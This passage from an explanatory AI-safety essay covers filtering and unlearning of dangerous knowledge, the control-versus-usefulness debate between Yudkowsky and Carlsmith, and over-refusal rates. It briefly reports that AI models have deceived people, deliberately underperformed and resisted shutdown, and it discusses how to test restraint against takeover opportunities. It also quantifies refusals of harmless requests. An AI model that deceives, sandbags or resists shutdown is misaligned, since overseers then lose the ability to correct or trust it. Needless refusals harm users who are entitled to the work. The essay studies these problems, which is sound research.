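| Unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model resisted relearning as well as the more broadly filtered model did, and kept more of the neighboring subjects. It did worse on general text, about as if it had been trained with 5% less computation. This general weakness may explain part of its resistance. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model that they had stopped training early, so that both were equally good at general text. The two relearned at about the same rate in the later stages.

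A separate experiment measured absorption in a 64-million-weight model trained on English and Spanish stories. The remaining weights learned only as much Spanish from 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000, or about 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. The trend is encouraging, but these models are tiny, and the researchers measured only how well they predict text.

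The newest version of this approach lets a developer keep the separated parts instead of deleting them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a model with a core module for general knowledge and an auxiliary module for each restricted subject. The operator can turn the auxiliary modules on or off, so one model can serve users with different permissions. When the researchers let data on a restricted subject also change the core, the model became better at that subject, but that ability became harder to separate from the rest of the model.

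None of this would help with red cars. The core would learn to drive from the blue clips, so a region reserved for red clips would have almost nothing left to learn, and the model could drive red cars almost as well after that region was deleted.

### Unlearning and a fresh set of weights

Most models in use have already learned things their developers would like to remove. Retraining from scratch on filtered data is expensive, so researchers have developed many ways to make a trained model unlearn. One is representation misdirection (RMU), the method used on the model that relearned so quickly in the Wikipedia experiment. RMU pushes the model's internal activity toward a random direction on forbidden text and keeps it unchanged on other text. This needs few labeled examples and little computation, but most of the knowledge stays in the weights.

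In the experiment with the copied English-only model, the hidden Korean remained in the old weights but did not pass to a model that started from random ones. Lee and colleagues therefore unlearned a subject in one model, then trained a fresh model to imitate the result. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper models. The distilled models relearned the subject much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

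To save computation, the researchers also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_old + α · β · N,

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if both α and β are 1, the model starts from scratch. Distillation then repairs the damage. Larger values of α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting, the method matched retraining on filtered data for 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

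They also tried to remove multiplication and division from a small model that had learned all four operations of arithmetic, while keeping addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left the model with 80% accuracy on the permitted problems and 1.3% on the forbidden ones. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling that result gave weaker protection than distilling the best method's. The team also applied the damage-and-repair method to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with 2 billion weights, to remove knowledge about biological and cyber threats. This slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88%. They suspect they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015% of the amount in its original pretraining set.

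### What it means to undo an example

The word "unlearning" covers two different goals. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define them by the model that a perfect method would produce. Let D be the training data, A(D) the result of training on it, and S the examples that somebody asks to remove. Untraining should produce a model like

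A(D without S),

as if those particular examples had never been there. Unlearning should remove the behavior that the examples illustrate. If S_full is the set of all examples of this behavior in D, the goal is a model like

A(D without S_full).

They illustrate this with a model that classifies shapes. The examples to remove are two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still gets those two circles right because it learned about circles from many other examples, but it gets the star wrong because it saw few other stars. After unlearning, it should get all circles and stars wrong.

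Deleting a person's records at their request is untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge using a sample of dangerous text is unlearning, because the sample never includes everything that taught the model the subject. A method that succeeds at one can fail at the other. Triantafillou and colleagues cite work on corrupted data in which untraining methods failed catastrophically when researchers had found only some of the corrupted examples.

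How much an example matters for untraining depends on its memorization score,

P(correct on x after training with x) − P(correct on x after training without x).

A mislabeled picture has a high score, since no model would predict the wrong label unless it had trained on that picture. A clip of a red car stopping at a light has a score near zero if the other clips show plenty of cars stopping at lights, so untraining it would leave the model as it was.

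Unlearning doesn't solve the problem for red cars either. If S_full contains every clip of a red car, then D without S_full is the data from a blue fleet, and a model produced by perfect unlearning, by this definition, would most likely still drive red cars. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviors for which removing a well-defined set of examples gives a meaningful comparison. They give edge detection as an example of an ability outside this limit, since a network may learn it from many kinds of picture. Keeping a safe distance from the car in front is a similar ability.

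### Why facts come out more easily than driving

A defender of filtering might reply that the filter was too narrow, and that removing enough data would remove any skill. The arithmetic experiment partly supports this. A model trained without multiplication and division was slow to learn them, although it could add and subtract. Models trained without Korean and Spanish also had to learn them almost from scratch, and a language is as much a skill as a collection of facts. So it is too simple to say that filtering works for facts and fails for skills.

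But multiplication has its own examples, and practicing addition doesn't teach much of it. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the permitted examples did teach the forbidden task. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of handwritten digits, using either only the digits 0 to 4 or only 5 to 9. Although the network had never seen the other five digits, it could also reconstruct them with little error, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes.

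Suppose that the permitted data teach a share s of what the forbidden task requires. As a rough estimate, a perfectly filtered model then needs

(1 − s) · T₀

of further training, where T₀ is what a model that knew none of it would need. The name of a particular virus protein is almost absent from texts on other subjects, so s is close to 0. For driving a red car, s is close to 1. If learning to drive takes a million clips and s is 0.9999, a hundred more are enough. The formula treats all lessons as interchangeable, which they aren't, but it shows why a better filter doesn't help here. The only way to lower s is to remove clips of blue cars as well, and by the time the model can't drive a red car, it can't drive a blue one.

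O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that their filtering succeeded because precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. Filtering seems to work much less well for general tendencies, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests. In earlier studies by other teams, models whose pretraining data contained less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models that had seen more of it.

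The filtered models did badly on questions about the excluded topics, but did well in an open-book test, where the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. The filter had removed the facts but not the ability to read a technical passage and use it, which the models could learn from the rest of their 550 billion tokens. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore be able to look up what it doesn't know, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same tool could look it up too.

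Filters also have to be very thorough when a model can learn a lot from a small amount of material. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases quoted in them. They add that some text improves a forbidden ability without containing any forbidden knowledge, so a filter for that knowledge would miss such text.

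Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers are harder to separate from useful ones than knowledge of virus proteins is, but easier than driving red cars is from driving blue ones. Cloud and colleagues note that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. A narrow filter might leave enough for a model to work out the rest, and one broad enough to prevent this might make the model useless for biology. They hope routing could isolate a smaller set of abilities, but concede that removing one may unavoidably harm others that depend on the same knowledge. None of these experiments settles how large the overlap is. They used harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, and mostly measured whether a model could predict text or answer exam questions, which is very different from carrying out a project. For software engineering, the skill Habryka was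 worried about, the overlap may be closer to that between driving red and blue cars, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether one means to repair it or exploit it.

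## What precise control costs, and how much of it is needed

The overlap between repairing programs and attacking them may be one case of a wider conflict between control and usefulness. A system is useful because it handles cases nobody listed in advance, such as when a driving model works on streets that weren't in its training clips. Complete control over how the model generalizes would mean deciding what it should do for every combination of features, but nobody can decide about combinations they haven't thought of.

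Yudkowsky makes a related argument in point 5 of *AGI Ruin*, where he describes a "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. If we only needed an object that does nothing dangerous, he writes, we could use a sponge. When people propose using AI only for some safe-sounding task, he usually answers either that the task actually requires a powerful system that isn't safe, or that doing it won't stop another company from building a dangerous system six months later.

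In points 10 and 11, he argues that a useful system has to generalize far beyond its training. Point 11 applies this to ability. A program can practice a video game millions of times, but nobody can risk a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, so a system that succeeds at it must rely on skills it learned elsewhere. Point 10 applies the argument to restraint. Developers can't let a lethally dangerous system harm its operators and then penalize it for doing so, so they have to train it where it can do little damage, and the restraint it learns there has to hold where it can do a great deal.

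### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a developer needs control over only a few features. The red-car rule depends on the color and the type of vehicle, while the weather and the city should make no difference to it. Suppose that 1,000 such irrelevant yes-or-no features vary at random in the training clips, each present half the time whatever the car's color. A rule that uses one of them instead of color, such as "drive if it is raining", agrees with the label on half the clips, so it fits all n clips with probability 1/2ⁿ. If we also count the opposite rules, such as "drive unless it is raining", there are 2,000 of them. The probability that any of them fits every clip is at most

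2,000 / 2ⁿ,

which is about 2 in a million for 30 clips. The developer doesn't have to list the features, as long as they vary.

Rare exceptions are much harder to exclude. A rule that differs from the intended one on a fraction ε of inputs fits n random clips with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the rule has a 37% chance of fitting 10,000 clips. Varying the data also doesn't help with a feature that stays constant throughout training. The reply works well for differences that come up often, but Yudkowsky is worried about situations that come up rarely or never in training.

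One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* suggested that narrow systems may be enough, for instance if they help people cooperate. Another expected most of the world to oppose an extremely ambitious AGI and prefer many more limited systems, which could still produce a lot of wealth. The filtering experiments give this some technical support, since a model can lack knowledge of one field and still be useful in most others.

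But whether narrow systems are enough depends largely on politics. One respondent who agreed with point 5 did so on the assumption that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. Of the four people who commented on that assumption, three called it unclear and one mostly disagreed with it. If companies and governments can hold back from building AGI, a developer can settle for a narrow system with less spillover into unwanted abilities. If they can't, Yudkowsky's second answer applies, however safe the narrow system is.

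A third respondent objected to point 10 by asking why anyone would rely on OOD generalization "as opposed to optimizing for what we want on the dangerous distribution". This is good advice for the car. The developer can put the model in a red car on a closed track and penalize it for driving. The method works when a failure during training does little harm. If a failure would be disastrous even during training, the developer has to train on an imitation of the situation, which will still differ from the real one in some ways. Other respondents suggested looking for similar failures in weaker systems, which would narrow the gap between training and use but still require some generalization.

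### Requests refused by mistake

The most visible drawback of control in current products is over-refusal, which is rare on most subjects. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions in nine languages to four commercial models and counted a refusal only when the model declined and gave no useful information. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time, o4-mini 0.03%, and Gemini-3-Flash never. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, or about 16 of its 3,600 responses, 14 of them in Swahili or Zulu.

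Some models also rarely refuse harmless requests on more sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The mistaken refusals mostly involved chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In Anthropic's test with harmful requests, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 99.78% of the time.

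Results in biology are very different. *RefusalBench* (2026) sorts research prompts into three tiers by sensitivity. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 55 of 60 attempts in the benign tier and all 60 in the borderline tier, while Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% of attempts across all three tiers. Neither model's refusals depended much on how sensitive the prompt was. The benign tier has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and other people might classify some of them differently.

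The refusals also depended on how the prompts were framed. Under one alternative framing, the refusal rate rose to 35.6% for Mistral and from 0.6% to 86.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro.

These tests used different models and questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable. They do suggest that the harmless requests models wrongly refuse are mainly those that resemble forbidden ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found more direct evidence of this when it tested a change that made three models refuse more. The harmless prompts that the models began to refuse were closer to the boundary than those they still answered. The harmful prompts that they still answered were also closer to it than those they began to refuse.

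A simple model shows what the developer can do about this. Suppose a program gives each request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. The scores of permitted and forbidden requests follow two bell curves of equal width, with centers d standard deviations apart. If the developer sets the threshold z standard deviations below the center of the forbidden requests, the program refuses a share

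Φ(z − d)

of the permitted ones, where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. A larger z makes the program stricter.

| Distance between the centers, d | Permitted requests refused if 2.3% of forbidden ones get through (z = 2) | Permitted requests refused if 0.13% get through (z = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% |

With a fixed d, the developer can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. A program that better distinguishes the two kinds of request has a larger d and makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

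Both patterns appear in reports on recent models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones, which looks like a stricter threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high proportion of harmful requests and had some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, which suggests better recognition.

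How much harmless work it is acceptable to block also depends on what the model could do if a forbidden request got through. Claude Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for the classifiers that screen its use, and expects them to keep blocking some harmless work. They block less of it than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. Permitted users can therefore have more of their work blocked on a more capable model, even as its safeguards improve.

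### Right and wrong hints

Training against an unwanted behavior can also remove a useful behavior that resembles it. Language models often change their answer when a user adds something like "I believe the answer is B", even if B is wrong. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer with or without such a hint. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked whether this training makes models ignore correct hints as well as wrong ones.

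Four methods were compared by training two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,213 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a hint. Each method trains the model to keep something different the same when the hint is added: BCT the text of its answer, ACT its internal activity, AttCT its attention patterns, and RMCT how often it gives the answer the hint suggests.

To measure harmful hint-following, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and counted how often a wrong hint made it give the suggested answer. For helpful hint-following, they took questions it answered wrongly on its own and counted how often a correct hint led it to the right answer. They then compared how far each rate fell:

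ratio = fall in helpful following / fall in harmful following.

Ideally, the ratio would be 0. A method counted as selective only if its ratio was at most 0.5. For Gemma, the ratio was between 1.10 and 1.32, depending on the method. For Llama, it was between 1.24 and 1.36 with three of the methods, and 3.55 with BCT, which barely reduced harmful following.

These two rates come from different questions, so the researchers also compared correct and wrong hints on the same questions, all of which the model got wrong without a hint. Before training, the models followed each kind of hint more than half the time. After training, both rates were far lower and had fallen by nearly the same amount.

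The training objective explains much of this, because a model can satisfy it perfectly by ignoring every hint. About 80% of the training hints were wrong. BCT's targets were the models' own answers without the hint, so on the 239 questions with a correct hint, the target disagreed with the hint 144 times for Gemma and 114 times for Llama. Those examples taught the models to reject correct hints. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that depended on whether the hint was correct, but these mostly weakened the whole effect without making it selective.

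Some loss of performance when the hint is correct may be unavoidable. The hints contain no evidence, so a model that doesn't know the answer can recognize a correct hint only if it can check the suggested option. But the training objective also matters. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues, who used hints that were correct half the time and rewarded models for correct answers instead of consistent ones. Those models didn't lose performance when the hint was correct.

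The training suppressed hint-following on some inputs where nobody wanted that, and it also failed to suppress it on others where the developer did. ACT removed 82% of Llama's harmful hint-following when the hint came before the answer options, as in training, but only 17% when it came after them. The original model had followed the hints in this comparison about equally often in both places. Training BCT with hints in four positions made it work at the end of the prompt as well, but on Llama this halved its effect on hints at the beginning.

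The study covers only two small models giving one-letter answers, and each training method used its own settings, so it is weak evidence about which method is best. It also found that the models still used the part of the network that carries hints to the answer. Resetting that part corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining mistakes caused by hints, compared with at most 12% for random parts of the same layers.

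### Stopping in unfamiliar situations

If a developer can't decide in advance what a model should do everywhere, the model could stop or ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* builds a research agenda around this idea. His example is a coffee-making robot that has only worked on an uncluttered surface. When it finds a vase in its way, its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. The developer could add vases to the training data, but no dataset covers everything, and the world keeps changing. Constant human supervision would be slow and expensive, and an AI supervisor could also generalize wrongly.

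Language models that use tools appear to lose little helpfulness when they are prompted to be more cautious. Plaut and his collaborators tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, with another language model scoring each result from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. One version of the prompt told the model to quit in certain situations, such as when it could not rule out harmful consequences. On average, this raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Only mentioning that the model was free to quit raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Safety improved most in the commercial models, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

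Plaut points out that these results come from a single set of tasks. He also did not test a prompt that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the option to quit may not be what helped. And a model can only quit if it notices that something might go wrong.

His group's experiment with the moved coin in CoinRun shows how difficult this can be. At each step, the agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of the level. If the agent asks at random in a share p of the levels, its average reward is

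(1 − p) · R_agent + p · R_mentor,

where R_agent and R_mentor are their average rewards when each plays alone. A method for detecting unfamiliar situations is worth using only if it does better than this for the same p. Several sophisticated methods did not. Plaut suspects that a small object in a new place is a subtler change than those they were designed to detect.

Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked for help when it did not strongly prefer any action. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was more likely to get help the longer a level took. Running to the wrong end of a CoinRun level does no harm, but if the wrong goal had been dangerous, help might have come too late.

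Abstention still requires choosing which features matter. Every new level is unfamiliar in some way, so a useful detector has to respond to the coin's position but not to every new arrangement of platforms. A driving model that stopped whenever anything was new would hardly ever drive, and one that checked only the road ahead for novelty would drive a red car on any familiar road.

Plaut and his collaborators have also proved that caution can work under certain assumptions. The difficulty for an agent that learns by trying things is that one action may lead to high reward forever and another to none, with no way back. If the agent can ask a mentor, there is a procedure for which both

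questions asked by time T / T → 0 and reward lost by time T / T → 0,

where the lost reward is the gap between the agent and the mentor. For illustration, if the number of questions grew like √T, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million. So the cost of asking can become negligible over time. But the proof assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and that lessons from one carry over to similar ones.

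Another of their results needs no mentor, but assumes that the reward for acting never changes by more than L for each unit of distance between situations. If the reward in a familiar situation is r, then at distance x it is at least

r − L · x.

The agent can therefore be sure that acting is worthwhile only up to a distance of r/L. Yudkowsky's example fits this badly, because repainting the car turns a permitted trip into a forbidden one. Unless the measure of distance gives color a lot of weight, L has to be very large, and the agent can be sure of almost nothing beyond what it already knows. To choose that weight, the developer has to know that color matters, and they would need the same knowledge to write good contrast examples.

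### How reliable the control has to be

The precision a developer needs depends on what happens when control fails. A company can correct a chatbot that gives a rude answer and try again. Now suppose a system will have N chances to cause an irreversible disaster and takes each one with probability p. The probability that it takes none is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN).

To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 chances, the failure rate per chance, p, has to be below about one in a million. Showing this would take about 3 million tests without a failure, all in situations like the real ones, because after n such tests the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

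Such tests may be impossible. To check directly whether an AI would reject an opportunity to take over, someone would have to give it that opportunity. The developer must therefore rely on training and tests with safe inputs, and can't learn from a failure on dangerous ones. Joe Carlsmith calls this challenge "generalization without room for mistakes" in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

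Carlsmith lists several things that make this harder. Even on safe inputs, people may be unable to judge whether the AI behaves well, or may recognize bad behavior but be unable to train it away. Some inputs are unavailable, such as a world in which someone really has cured cancer. The AI may deliberately work against the tests, and its internal processes are hard to understand. Fewer tests are safe as models improve, because a more capable AI can do serious damage in more kinds of situations.

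Control doesn't have to be perfect, in Carlsmith's view, because an AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if he had the chance, although the friend has never had it. Engineers landed people on the Moon without being able to practice the whole mission safely first. Success with one set of dangerous inputs would also be some evidence about the next, though each new set is another attempt with no room for failure.

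In the series' eighth essay, Carlsmith argues that the required precision also depends on what the AI is for. He accepts that if an AI pursues its own long-term aims with extreme power, even small flaws in those aims could ruin the future. But he thinks there is more room for error with an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power. He compares this to image recognition. Image models have features that people don't share, and specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person can fool them, but the models can still be reliable enough for real use, even outside their training distribution.

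The comparison is fair for ordinary mistakes, since a misclassified cat does little harm. It is weaker if failures are catastrophic, or if somebody searches for the inputs that cause them. Carlsmith recognizes much of this. He thinks motivations unlike human ones make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations, and that relying on such an AI when it is smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. He hopes somewhat weaker systems will follow instructions about as reliably as current ones do, and that people can use them for safety research before they need to trust stronger ones.

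Yudkowsky doesn't ask for perfection either. In the preamble to his list, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that completed its task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how likely restraint learned on safe inputs is to carry over to dangerous ones.

Current systems already have trouble staying within their limits. Carlsmith notes that AI models have been willing to deceive people, deliberately underperform and resist being shut down, though so far mostly for goals that people can understand, such as completing a task.

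Stuart Armstrong, whose group developed the ACE method, doubts that developers can make AI reliable enough by correcting failures one at a time. He thinks today's designs have a fundamental weakness in unfamiliar situations, so new OOD failures appear after every patch. He thinks this is why self-driving cars, for example, still need human oversight. He proposes building in an explicit procedure for extending human values to new situations, starting with the ability to notice that a situation is new. He concedes that this would probably make AI generally more capable, which carries its own risk.

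Armstrong also concedes that both sides can interpret the record of patches as support for their view. If each patch halved the failure rate, ten patches would reduce it about a thousandfold, but not to zero. That could be plenty for a delivery robot but far too little for a system that could cause a disaster. The record would be clearer evidence against patching if failures stopped becoming rarer or the remaining ones became more harmful.

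In early 2025, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, reviewed a related dispute about whether an AI's abilities or its good motivations generalize further. The optimists he discusses, including Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge, argue that it is usually easier to know what people want than how to achieve it. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he is against making one. An AI that has learned human preferences could similarly apply them to things nobody can do yet.

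The pessimists reply that an AI may change its own situation. Byrnes describes an AI that produces new ideas, keeps the ones that make sense, and builds on them without limit, as human science does. This would give it options and concepts that did not exist when its developers trained it. He compares the developers to an imaginary designer who gave early humans a taste for sweet food because it helped them survive. The designer returns 100,000 years later and finds people satisfying that taste with ice cream, something the designer never expected.

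Close supervision could make a large difference, because the designer in the story was away the whole time. Byrnes thinks supervision works best while people take part in nearly every step, as they did with the models of early 2025. He is less sure about an AI that makes discoveries by itself, since it might also rethink its own motives. He considers that case neither safe by default nor hopeless. The models available when he wrote did little open-ended learning of this kind yet, so he thinks their good behavior could not settle the question.
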